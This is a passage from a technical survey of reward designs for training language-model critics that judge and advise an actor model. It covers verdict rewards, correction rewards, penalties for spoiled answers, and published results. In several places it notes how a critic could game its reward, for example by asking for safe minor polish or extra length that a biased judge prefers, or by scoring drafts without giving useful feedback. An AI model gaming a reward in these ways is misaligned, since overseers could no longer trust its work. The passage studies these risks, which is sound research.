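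Xie and colleagues interpret this as the critic recommending major changes where a program needs them. Two less favorable explanations also fit. The critic might often tell the actor to start again, as fine-tuning had taught it to do with programs that failed every test, or it might prescribe a different algorithm. The paper doesn't report the similarity for the critic after fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the correction reward.

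The published examples look more like over-prescriptive advice. In one problem, numbers are arranged in a circle, each neighbouring pair is marked equal or unequal, and the program must decide whether the marks are consistent. The critic correctly locates the error where the circle closes, then tells the actor to use a union-find structure, which tracks groups of equal elements. This works but is more than the problem needs, because the marks are inconsistent only when exactly one is "unequal".

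In another example, the task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The original program scans the string once for each symbol and adds the two counts, so it counts some substrings twice. The critic identifies the mishandled overlap, but recommends looping over every substring and counting its symbols rather than fixing the double counting. The new program is easier to get right, but much slower on long strings.

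This second example comes from LiveCodeBench, where slow programs became more common.

| Programs on LiveCodeBench | Timed out | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10.54% | 30.54% |
| Revised with GPT-4o as critic | 8.93% | 32.32% |
| Revised with the trained critic | 16.61% | 33.21% |

If every program that timed out counts as a failure, failures from other causes fell from 58.9% on the first attempt to 50.2% with the trained critic. The revisions therefore removed many wrong outputs, but additional timeouts offset most of the benefit. Xie and colleagues suggest that the revised programs take longer to run because they are more comprehensive. The reward is 1 for any program that passes, however slow, so it doesn't train the critic to favor efficient algorithms unless slower ones exceed the time limit. Including running time in the reward would address this directly.

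### When a judge replaces the oracle

Dialogue and summaries have no reference answer to check a revision against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCO (refinement-oriented critique optimisation), which instead rewards a critique when a judging model prefers the revised text to the original. For each critique, the actor writes five revisions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, to offset any preference for one position. Each comparison scores 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critique's utility, $u(c)$, is the average of the ten scores.

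The training target comes from the usual trade-off between reward and distance from the starting critic. If $p(c)$ is the starting critic's probability of writing critique $c$, the ideal critic writes it with probability

$$p^*(c) = \frac{p(c)\,e^{u(c)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL term and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. RCO estimates $Z$ from four critiques of the same text and trains the critic to match the formula. Adding the same amount to the utility of every critique changes $Z$ by the same factor and leaves $p^*$ alone. So, as with group comparison, the benefit of merely having a second attempt cancels out.

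That benefit is also large on these tasks. Yu and colleagues tested five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters on dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code, using GPT-4 as the judge. A score of 50 means the revisions are no better than the originals.

| Feedback to the actor | Average utility |
|---|---|
| None, the actor refines its own text | 72.6 |
| Critiques from the five critics before training | 63.6 to 75.8 |
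| The same critics, trained on a judge's preferences between critiques | 72.3 to 74.2 |
| The same critics, trained with RCO | 78.8 to 84.3 |

Three of the five untrained critics did worse than no critique. All five did better after training with RCO, but refining without a critique achieved about two-thirds of the best critic's gain over 50. Critics trained on a judge's preferences between critiques were barely more useful than no critique. This suggests that how good a critique looks is a poor guide to its effect on the revision, although preference training and RCO also used different training algorithms.

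The judge's preference also counts a slight improvement as much as a large one. On dialogue, RCO with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the critic reached a utility of 90.4, compared with 75.2 without a critique. When GPT-4 rated the same kinds of revision from 1 to 10, the averages were much closer, at 7.28 and 6.96. A critic could therefore earn a high reward by asking for safe, minor polish, which is a form of vague advice. If the judge favours longer answers, the critic could also earn reward by asking for detail the text may not need. Testing with a different judge reduces the risk that the critic has learned only one model's preferences, but two judges may share the same bias.

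For mathematics, code and factual questions, Yu and colleagues checked the revisions against reference answers and unit tests. On all ten benchmarks, RCO gave higher accuracy than both the untrained critics and those trained on preferences between critiques, so its gains there did not come only from matching a judge's preferences. The dialogue and summary results have no such check.

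## Combining verdict and correction rewards

A critic rewarded only for verdicts can give empty advice, and one rewarded only for corrections mostly learns to object more or less readily, so several groups have used both rewards. The critic can train on verdicts first and corrections later, or on both from the start. The designer can add the two rewards or make the correction reward depend on a correct verdict (gating). Either way, the designer must choose the relative weight of the two rewards.

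### What a mixture does to the threshold

Suppose the critic's reward is $r_{\text{refine}} + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the verdict. In the decision model, objecting now beats endorsing by

$$q\,h - (1-q)\,b + \beta\,(2q-1),$$

so the objection threshold is

$$q^* = \frac{b+\beta}{b+h+2\beta}.$$

With $h = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.56. The combined threshold is a weighted average of the $r_{\text{refine}}$ threshold and 1/2, with weights $b+h$ and $2\beta$. The verdict term therefore has the most influence when objections rarely change whether the actor's answer is right.

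Tang and colleagues use a gated reward. A correct verdict earns 1. If the answer was wrong and the critic called it wrong, the critic also earns $\lambda$ times the share of revisions that are right. Objecting earns $q(1+\lambda h)$ on average and endorsing earns $1-q$, which puts the threshold at

$$q^* = \frac{1}{2+\lambda h}.$$

The table compares the two designs for three of the earlier actors and for the proof the actor can almost never fix ($h = 0.02$, $b = 0.3$).

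| Actor | $r_{\text{refine}}$ alone | Added, $\beta = 0.2$ | Added, $\beta = 0.9$ | Gated, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Hard proof | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Adding the rewards moves the threshold closer to 1/2, whether it was above or below. Gating always puts it below 1/2, so the critic favours objecting. The spoiling rate $b$ doesn't appear in the gated formula, because the critic loses its verdict reward for a false alarm whether or not the actor then spoils the answer. With MiniMax-M2.1's rates, a critic under the gated reward would object to an answer with a 60% chance of being wrong, although objecting lowers expected accuracy by about 0.07.

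If final accuracy is all that matters, $r_{\text{refine}}$ already sets the best threshold for a given actor, and adding a verdict term can only move the threshold away from that optimum. The loss is small in the worked example with $\beta = 0.2$, where the critic wrongly objects only when $q$ is between 0.56 and 0.60, and each such objection lowers expected accuracy by at most 0.022.

The verdict term does make learning easier. When $q = 0.8$, objecting earns only 0.10 more than endorsing under $r_{\text{refine}}$, but 0.22 more with the verdict term added. The extra 0.12 doesn't depend on whether the revision happens to succeed. So if a mixture produces better revisions than a correction reward alone, it is probably because training on corrections alone stopped well short of the best critic.

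### Why the weight may not act as written

GRPO can cancel this weight, as it can with weighted verdict rewards. Suppose four of eight critiques call a wrong answer wrong, the other four call it right, and no revision succeeds. Only the verdict term varies, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether $\beta$ is 0.2 or 0.9. If all eight critiques call the answer wrong and only some revisions succeed, only the correction term varies, and its weight cancels. The weight therefore matters only in groups where both terms vary. GRPO can also rescale rewards for critiques of right and wrong answers by different amounts, so its effective threshold may differ from the one given by the formulas above, which hold for RLOO.

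In the second case, a correction term can still separate good advice from bad when the critic would learn nothing from a verdict reward alone.

*GDPO* (2026), which deals with training on several rewards at once, points out a related loss of information. For example, in one group of eight critiques, four might get the verdict right and lead to a repair while the other four do neither. In a second group, four might get the verdict right and four get it wrong, with none leading to a repair. GRPO normalises the summed reward, so both groups end up with advantages of +1 and −1. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales across the batch. Before the rescaling, the advantages are +2 and −2 in the first group and still +1 and −1 in the second.

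For critics, normalising the two rewards separately could overvalue lucky corrections. If one revision in eight succeeds, its critique gets +2.65 for the correction, whereas a correct verdict gets only +1 when half the verdicts are correct. Averaging the correction reward over several revisions per critique would reduce this problem.

### Verdicts first, then both

Xi and colleagues designed their two-stage method after seeing each correction reward improve the verdicts on one class of answers and worsen them on the other. The first stage trains the critic on $r_{\text{dis}}$ for 500 steps, with a KL term that holds it near the fine-tuned critic. The second stage trains it for another 500 steps on

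$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where the KL term now holds it near the critic from the end of the first stage. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, the first stage improved verdicts on both right and wrong answers, and the second increased repairs while reducing harmful flips.

The next table shows results, in percent, with Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and actor. Without a critic, the actor scored 36.9 on MATH and 50.0 on AQuA. The correction-only row is the paper's own version of CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method.

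| Training after fine-tuning | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 66.5 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Correction reward only | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Verdict stage only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Mixed stage only | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Verdict stage, then corrections without verdict terms | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
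| Verdict stage, then mixed stage | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |

On MATH, the verdict and correction rewards, each used alone, lead to nearly equal revision scores (46.1 and 45.9), but the verdict reward leads by more than nine points on verdicts. These figures give someone who needs only better revisions little reason to prefer either reward, though the verdict reward takes less compute. The comparison is loose because the correction-only critic used GRPO and the others used RLOO.

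The full method has the highest score in every column, but it trained for twice as long as a critic with one stage, so it is harder to tell how much the order of the stages helped. The mixed stage alone beat the verdict stage alone on both MATH measures, presumably in the same 500 steps. This suggests that a critic can learn both skills together from the start. Putting a verdict stage before the mixed stage added another 1.0 point on revisions and 3.1 on verdicts, but 500 more steps of the mixed reward might have added as much.

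A second pass through both stages raised MATH accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 49.5% and then to 51.0%. The verdict stage added 0.9 points, down from 1.7 in the first pass, and the mixed stage added 1.5, down from 2.7. Both stages still improved accuracy, so the critic could learn more after 1,000 steps.

The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict reward in the second stage, because Xi and colleagues removed the KL term along with it. With both removed, verdict accuracy on AQuA fell to 61.6%, about where it was before any reinforcement learning. The second stage therefore needs something to keep the critic's verdicts accurate, but that could be either the verdict reward or the KL term.

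The weights matter here, and the paper gives conflicting values for them. The description of the experiments sets $\beta_1$ at 0.2 and the KL coefficient $\beta_2$ at 0.01, while the sensitivity appendix gives final values of 0.9 and 0.95. With the larger KL coefficient, moving from 50% objections to 99% would carry a penalty of about 1.5, which is more than the reward for a correct revision. The critic could then hardly change how often it objects, whatever the verdict reward. With the smaller coefficient, the penalty is only 0.016, so it would mostly be up to the verdict reward to keep the critic from objecting almost every time.

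With the verdict terms in place, the choice of correction reward had little effect. Replacing $r_{\text{refine}}$ with $r_{\text{correction}}$ lowered MATH accuracy after revision from 48.6% to 47.7% and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 82.0%. The decision model still predicts a difference for the example actor, with a threshold of 0.39 instead of 0.56 when $\beta_1 = 0.2$, but the gap is smaller than without a verdict term, where the thresholds are 0.23 and 0.60.

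### How far to trust the gains

Xi and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, but their sensitivity test gives a rough idea of the noise. On GSM8K, they slightly changed one weight at a time.

| Changed weight | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.01, 0.9 and 0.95) | 75.89% | 87.44% |
| First-stage KL weight to 0.008 or 0.012 | 74.60%, 74.22% | 86.24%, 87.10% |
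| Verdict weight $\beta_1$ to 0.88 or 0.92 | 74.60%, 74.68% | 86.18%, 86.09% |
| Second-stage KL weight $\beta_2$ to 0.93 or 0.97 | 74.68%, 74.37% | 85.99%, 85.74% |

Moving $\beta_1$ from 0.90 to 0.92 shifts the example actor's threshold by less than 0.001, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Because the two rewards are nearly identical, the drop is most likely chance variation between runs. The chosen setting is also the best of the seven, so its score is probably inflated. The other six average 74.5% after revision and 86.2% on verdicts.

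Even those averages are well above the correction-only critic's 70.6% and 76.7%, so the advantage on GSM8K looks real. The one-point differences in the MATH ablation are much less certain, even though MATH has a larger test set. The gaps in verdict accuracy are larger and more convincing.

The table below shows the full method's lead over the correction-only critic, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | After revision, 3B | After revision, 7B | Verdicts, 3B | Verdicts, 7B |
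|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | +4.5 | +13.5 | +13.8 |
| GSM8K | +5.3 | +6.4 | +10.7 | +7.0 |
| AQuA | +3.1 | +0.8 | +7.7 | +6.4 |

The 0.8 points on AQuA amount to two questions. With Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K, the lead was 9.0 points on verdicts but only 0.75 points, or about ten questions, on revisions. Verdicts improved more than revisions in all of these comparisons.

Better verdicts probably don't fully explain the better revisions. Xi and colleagues also ran a test in which the oracle judged the first answers, so the critic only had to supply useful feedback. If the actor revised only its wrong answers, the scores imply that Qwen2.5-3B repaired 21% of them on MATH with the correction-only critic and 26% with the two-stage critic. The corresponding rates on GSM8K were 18% and 37%. Some of the difference between the critics could still reflect judgement, since a critic that judges a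 wrong answer to be right can offer little useful feedback on it.

On unfamiliar, harder questions, combining the rewards reduced the critic's leniency but did not eliminate it. On TheoremQA, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the actor, the two-stage critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the correction-only critic. But 78% of the answers were wrong, so always answering "wrong" would have been more accurate than either critic. Accuracy after revision was 30.4% with the two-stage critic and 29.0% with the correction-only critic.

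Xi and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct critic on 30,000 questions from several subjects and tested it on AIME 2025, with General-Reasoner-7B as the actor. The actor got 6.67% right. The fine-tuned critic's verdict accuracy was also 6.67%, which is what a critic that endorses everything would get. Two-stage training raised it to 30.1%, so the critic still endorsed at least two-thirds of the wrong answers. This is more likely because wrong answers to these problems look right to the critic than because its threshold is badly placed. An informed critic facing so many wrong answers would object to most of them at any threshold in the first table except that of $r_{\text{refine}}$ on the hard proof.

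### Paying for repairs only after a correct verdict

Tang and colleagues trained critics from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with GRPO. They balanced the data by keeping at most one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. The first 600 steps used $\lambda = 0$, a pure verdict reward, and the next 300 used $\lambda = 1$.

The stages were ordered this way to save computation. In the second stage, the actor writes eight revisions for each critique, so one answer can require 64 revisions. Averaging the eight revisions makes the correction reward much less noisy. In the earlier example, it would raise the share of the variance due to critique quality from 5% to about 29%.

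Tang and colleagues also ran the control that the two-stage experiment lacks. They trained a Qwen critic on the verdict reward alone for the extra steps and compared it with the critic that switched to both rewards.

| Training of the Qwen2.5-14B critic | AIME25 | AIME24 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
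| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

With equal extra training, the correction reward raised the actor's accuracy after one revision by 1.6, 1.3 and 2.1 points on the three benchmarks. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from the verdict reward, since continued training on verdicts alone achieved between 74% and 83% of the full method's gain.

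Part of the reason is that, during testing, the actor revises an answer only if the critic judges it wrong, so better verdicts raise the score even when the advice stays the same. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are right, and the actor fixes 10% of the wrong answers it revises and spoils 30% of the right ones. If the critic objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, the actor ends with 22.4 right answers on average. If the critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, the actor ends with 25.2. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the critic learned to give better advice.

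For the R1-distilled critic, the second stage raised the score on AIME25 from 55.1% to 56.3% but did not improve it on AIME24 (73.5% to 72.8%) or Olympiad (80.4% to 80.3%), even though the critic had trained for 300 more steps by then. Tang and colleagues ran no equal-training control for this model. One possible explanation is that a reasoning model already gives the actor usable advice once its verdict is right, so it has less to learn from the correction reward.

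Outside mathematics, the second stage added 1.1 points for the Qwen critic on both LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the R1-distilled critic, it added 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.3 on GPQA-Diamond. These gains, too, include the effect of the extra training.

All the scores are averages over 1,000 random draws from stored answers. Averaging reduces the noise from the choice of answers but does not measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The consistency of the Qwen gains across the three benchmarks is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

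Tang and colleagues don't report repairs and harmful flips separately, so it is unclear whether the gate made these critics object more, as the decision model predicts. Another test suggests that the second stage didn't seriously harm the verdicts. The actor wrote many solutions to each problem, the critic removed those it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer was taken as the final answer. With 64 solutions per problem on AIME25, the Qwen critic's result rose from 22.4% to 24.4% during the second stage, and the R1-distilled critic's rose from 67.1% to 68.1%. On AIME24, the Qwen critic's result rose by 2.8 points and the R1-distilled critic's fell by 0.3.

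A gate makes the correction reward depend on a correct verdict, but it doesn't test whether the critic's reason is correct. A critic can correctly say "wrong", blame a sound step, and still receive the full correction reward if the actor finds the real error on its own. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* uses a single score instead of adding separate terms. One judging model reads the task, the first response, the critique and the revision, and scores them together. The paper compares this with two narrower rewards, one for the quality of the critique alone, averaged over six criteria such as specificity and faithfulness, and one for whether the response improved. The joint score can reflect whether the advice led to the improvement, but this relies on the judge to recognise the link.

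### A quality score in place of a verdict

A critic can also give a score instead of a two-way verdict. Xi and colleagues adapted their method to news summaries this way, with a separate reward model taking the place of the oracle and rating each summary from 1 to 10. The critic's verdict reward is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|s - o|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $s$ is the critic's score, $o$ the reward model's rating and $\delta$ the largest error that still earns anything. The average error of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct critic's scores fell from 2.77 to 0.98. Since the ratings are themselves graded, a middle score can be the best choice.

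*ProCrit*, from May 2026, uses a score differently. Its sarcasm critic, built like the actor on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes feedback and a score $s$ of 0, 1 or 2. Its reward is the sum of a term for correct format, a score term and a correction term. The score term is $s-1$ if the actor's first answer is right and $1-s$ if it is wrong. Averaged over the critic's uncertainty, this equals

$$(s-1)(1-2q).$$

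The expression is linear in $s$, so the best score is 2 when $q$ is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. A score of 1 always earns zero, so it is never better than both of the others. The reward therefore pushes the critic toward scores of 0 and 2, even though its instructions reserve 1 for reasoning that is on the right track but weak. The critic's reinforcement learning also had no KL penalty to keep its scoring close to what it was before. *ProCrit* doesn't report how the scores were distributed after training, so the shift toward 0 and 2 remains a prediction.

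If the critic gives only scores of 0 and 2, its score becomes a guess at whether the answer is right. That would matter because the actor later trains on these scores as a measure of the quality of its reasoning. A squared penalty would preserve the middle score of 1. If the critic earned $1-(s/2-k)^2$, with $k$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a score of 1 would be best whenever $q$, the probability that the answer is right, is between 0.25 and 0.75.

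The correction term gives +1 for a repair, −1 for a spoiled answer and 0 otherwise. The stated purpose of the zero is to treat feedback that brings no improvement as neutral, so that the critic doesn't learn to give generic feedback. But these are the values of $r_{\Delta}$, and the critic trains on groups of eight critiques of the same draft, so the updates are the same as under $r_{\text{refine}}$. Zero therefore isn't neutral in training, because when some critiques lead the actor to spoil a right answer, the others in the group get a positive advantage, however generic they are.

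The actor revises every draft and sees the feedback but not the score. The reward doesn't require the score and feedback to agree, so a critic could learn to score a draft as wrong while writing feedback that suggests no changes. Because there are only two possible labels, telling the actor that a draft's label is wrong also reveals the right one.

The next table gives F1 scores for detecting sarcasm in two versions of a Twitter dataset.

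| Critic | MMSD2.0 | MMSD |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, first draft only | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| All three reward terms | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Without the score term | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Without the correction term | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Without the format term | 82.4 | 80.1 |

The combination did best, but the differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. On MMSD2.0, dropping the format term lowered the score by 0.7 points, more than the 0.5 lost by dropping the correction term. The format term rewards correct tags, which can't teach the critic anything about sarcasm. It might help by keeping the output readable, but the loss could also be noise, in which case the losses from dropping the other two terms could be noise too.

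On RedEval, a set of Reddit posts not used in training, revision with the finished critic lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 85.7%. The actor correctly identified about nine more of the 395 sarcastic posts but mislabelled about 24 more of the 609 sincere ones.

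## Penalising feedback that turns right answers wrong

A designer can subtract a penalty $\mu$ from the critic's reward whenever the actor changes a right answer to a wrong one, to make such changes rarer. The penalty makes the critic less likely to object to any answer, including wrong ones, so it improves a critic that objects too much but makes a lenient critic worse.

### What the penalty does to the threshold

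The penalty widens the gap in reward between "kept right" and "spoiled" from $B$ to $B+\mu$, so the objection threshold becomes

$$q^* = \frac{b\,(B+\mu)}{b\,(B+\mu) + hH}.$$

For the example actor ($h = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$), adding $\mu = 1$ to $r_{\text{refine}}$ raises the threshold for objecting from 0.60 to 0.75. If an answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, an objection has a 0.14 chance of repairing it and a 0.09 chance of spoiling it, so objecting raises expected accuracy by 0.05. But each spoiled answer now subtracts 2 from the reward, so objecting lowers the expected reward by 0.04, and the critic endorses the answer.

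Adding $\mu = 0.8$ to $r_{\text{correction}}$ works better. It widens a gap from 0.2 to 1, which raises the threshold from 0.23 to 0.60.

| Actor | $r_{\text{refine}}$ | $r_{\text{refine}}$, $\mu = 1$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$ | $r_{\text{correction}}$, $\mu = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

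With $\mu = 0.8$, $r_{\text{correction}}$ has the same threshold as $r_{\text{refine}}$ for every actor, because a repair and a flip then count equally. That threshold is best if only final accuracy matters, and adding any penalty to $r_{\text{refine}}$ moves the threshold too far. The penalty still makes sense if turning a right answer wrong does more harm than missing a repair, as it might when the actor is editing software that people already use. Setting $\mu = 1$ under $r_{\text{refine}}$ gives one flip the same weight as two repairs.

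A negative reward is not necessarily a penalty in this sense. $r_{\Delta}$ gives −1 when feedback turns a right answer wrong, but its gap is still 1, and the critics that Xi and colleagues trained on it became lenient.

Whether a critic needs the penalty depends on which mistakes it makes, which varies by setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) counts the errors of critics that agree or disagree with another model's answer in a debate. Wrong answers that the critic endorsed made up 7% to 20% of all answers. Right answers that it objected to made up only 0.8% to 1.7% on one benchmark, but 3.0% to 10.7% on Code Contests. For most of these critics, a flip penalty would target the rarer mistake and make the more common one worse. A verdict term is safer when it isn't known which way a critic errs, because it moves the threshold towards 1/2 from either side.

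A designer could also penalise every objection to a right answer, whether or not the actor gives in. In the decision model, a false-alarm penalty of $b\mu$ has the same effect as a flip penalty of $\mu$, so for the example actor, a penalty of 0.3 per false alarm is equivalent to 1 per flip. But only the flip penalty also rewards the critic for wording objections so that the actor is less likely to abandon a right answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives some evidence that wording matters. In its tests, critiques of the structure of the reasoning produced few flips, which the paper attributes to their not saying that the answer was wrong. The tests used prompted critics rather than trained ones, and only 20 right answers per model.

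### When GRPO cancels the penalty

If all the critiques in a group concern the same right answer, a correction reward can take only two values, and GRPO cancels the size of the gap between them, just as it can cancel the weight on a verdict reward. Adding a flip penalty to a pure correction reward under GRPO therefore changes only that reward's weight relative to other terms, such as a reward for correct format. For the same reason, $r_{\text{correction}}$ and $r_{\text{refine}}$ produce the same updates under GRPO. Xi and colleagues could see a difference between them because they used RLOO, which preserves the size of the gap.

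A simple way round this is to show the critic twice as many right answers. This has the same effect on the $r_{\text{refine}}$ threshold as setting $\mu = 1$, and GRPO can't cancel it because it changes the number of groups instead of the rewards within them.

*ProCrit* happens to test the cancellation. It trains the actor as well as the critic, rewarding the actor with 1 for a right revision plus an "improvement" term of +1 for a repair and −1 for a flip. With two possible labels, this term equals the revision's correctness minus the draft's. It therefore doubles the reward gap between right and wrong revisions whether the draft was right or wrong, even though it looks like a flip penalty. GRPO, which here compares revisions of the same draft, removes the doubling. Dropping the term nevertheless lowered the F1 score after revision from 83.1 to 82.6 on MMSD2.0 and from 80.7 to 79.7 on MMSD.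 Either the greater relative weight of the format reward caused the drop, or differences of a point are within the noise.

### Penalising the model that gives in

*ReCrit*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed results on a penalty for changing right answers to wrong ones, but the penalty applies to the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a science question, then receives a fixed template instead of feedback written by a critic, and answers again. The template challenges the answer, asks for verification or expresses approval, and contains no information about the question. Its tone is random, so the model can't learn that criticism always means "change the answer".

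Even Qwen3-Max, a large model, changed 6.98% of its answers on TRQA, a set of biomedical questions, from right to wrong after such feedback. *ReCrit* describes this figure in its introduction as a share of the initially right answers, but it is consistent with the accuracies only as a share of all answers. About 13.6% of the initially right answers therefore became wrong.

*ReCrit* assigns +1.0 to a wrong answer that is repaired, +0.6 to a right answer kept right, −1.0 to a right answer turned wrong and −0.1 to a wrong answer left wrong. With the example actor, these weights would give a separate critic a threshold of 0.69, or 0.45 if the −1.0 were replaced by 0. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.60, which would require a weight of −0.5 for right answers turned wrong, so *ReCrit*'s weights would make the critic somewhat too cautious for this actor.

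Average accuracy after feedback across chemistry, biomedicine and earth science rose from 38.15% to 51.49% with Qwen3.5-4B and from 45.40% to 55.59% with Qwen3.5-9B. Ordinary GRPO on final answers reached only 40.54% with the 4B model. The next table shows results for the 9B model as *ReCrit* adds one component at a time. The repaired and spoiled columns are shares of all questions, and the two rates are calculated from these shares and the initial accuracies.

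| Version | Repaired | Spoiled | Repair rate | Flip rate | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 45.40% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89% | 3.72% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 45.03% |
| Separate rewards for the four transitions | 7.54% | 3.33% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 50.12% |
| The weights above | 7.27% | 2.17% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 51.24% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 15.2% | 3.6% | 53.00% |
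| Finalisation module | 13.54% | 4.58% | 25.4% | 9.8% | 55.59% |

The final-answer reward increased repairs and flips by about the same amount, so accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that the untrained model changed the correctness of only about 5% of its answers. The final reward therefore depended almost entirely on the first answer and gave little information about when to change it. A critic trained on several critiques of one answer doesn't have this problem, because the first answer is the same throughout the group, so the failure of the final-answer reward here is weak evidence against using $r_{\text{refine}}$ for a critic.

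The change to the chosen weights is the closest thing to a test of the penalty. If the previous version weighted all four transitions equally, the change raised the number of repairs needed to offset one flip from 1 to 1.45. Flips fell by a third and repairs hardly changed, which is the direction the threshold formula predicts, with a better trade-off than predicted. The difference is small, though, because the test sets have about 620 questions in total, so 1.16 percentage points is roughly seven questions.

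The last step, finalisation, reverses the earlier reduction in harmful flips. A separately fine-tuned model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. This step raised accuracy by 2.59 points but nearly tripled the flips, probably because the model can overrule a right answer and was trained without the flip penalty. The 9B model gained 10.2 points in total, 7.6 of them before this step. With the 4B model, the complete system turned an average of 5.5% of all answers from right to wrong, up from 1.4%, and 19.1% from wrong to right, up from 0.3%. The final accuracies alone don't show the increase in harmful flips, which the method was designed to prevent.

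*ReCrit* also varied the penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, flips rose but repairs fell sharply. In the decision model, this penalty increases $H$ and so encourages revision, which explains the other changes but not the fall in repairs. Repairs probably fell because the model began changing answers it could not improve, which lowered $h$.

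*ReCrit* also rewards inaction because of a shortcut in its training. To save time, it stops waiting once 75% of the second answers in a batch are finished and treats the rest as unchanged from the first answers. If the first answer was right and the second is unfinished, the model earns a reward of 0.6 even though it hasn't resisted any feedback. Accuracy was 56.42% when training waited for all the answers, 55.59% at the 75% setting and 53.59% at 60%.

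Applying this result to critics is an inference. Penalising the actor teaches it to reject bad criticism, whereas penalising the critic teaches it to keep quiet. If the repair and flip rates above stand in for $h$ and $b$, the $r_{\text{refine}}$ threshold for a critic of the 9B model would be 0.54 before training and 0.19 after training but before the finalisation module. A critic of the trained actor could therefore raise far more doubts, because a mistaken objection would do less damage. However, real critiques contain specific arguments, and a model that has learned to resist an empty challenge might still give in to a detailed but mistaken one.

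### Penalising false alarms in question answering

In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to object less. The actor, a 7-billion-parameter model, searches Wikipedia before answering. The critic, built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, checks the actor's reasoning and sources. It gives a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure", then locates any error, explains it and suggests a fix. It trained on 5,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

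There is no direct oracle in this design. A stronger language model with access to the reference answer writes several critiques of each example, and their majority verdict becomes the label. The first training stage, called Conservative Judgement Alignment, combines a format reward, penalties for trivial or generic feedback, and these rewards for verdicts:

| Critic's verdict | Reward if the label is "correct" | Reward if the label is "incorrect" | Reward if the label is "unsure" |
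|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Incorrect" | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| "Unsure" | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The −1.0 penalty applies to every false alarm, even if the actor ignores it. The critic gets 1.7 less reward for objecting to a correct answer than for endorsing it, and 0.8 less for missing an error than for objecting to it. Leaving aside the cases labelled "unsure", the critic therefore maximises its expected reward by objecting only when the probability of an error is above 1.7/2.5 = 0.68, whatever the actor does.

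Xiao and colleagues describe the reward as allowing the critic to abstain when it is uncertain, but it trains the critic not to, because "unsure" is never the best verdict, whatever the critic believes. Even at $q = 0.68$, where the two definite verdicts are equally good, each earns 0.02 on average and "unsure" earns −0.1. When the label is "unsure", the best verdict is "correct". If "unsure" earned 0.1 for both right and wrong answers, it would be the best verdict when $q$ is between 0.60 and 0.73. Training did reduce both "unsure" and "incorrect" verdicts.

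The next table gives the published results for each stage. Xiao and colleagues call the first two columns corrected answers and harmful edits, but they don't make the denominators clear. A language model judged the accuracy of the final answers.

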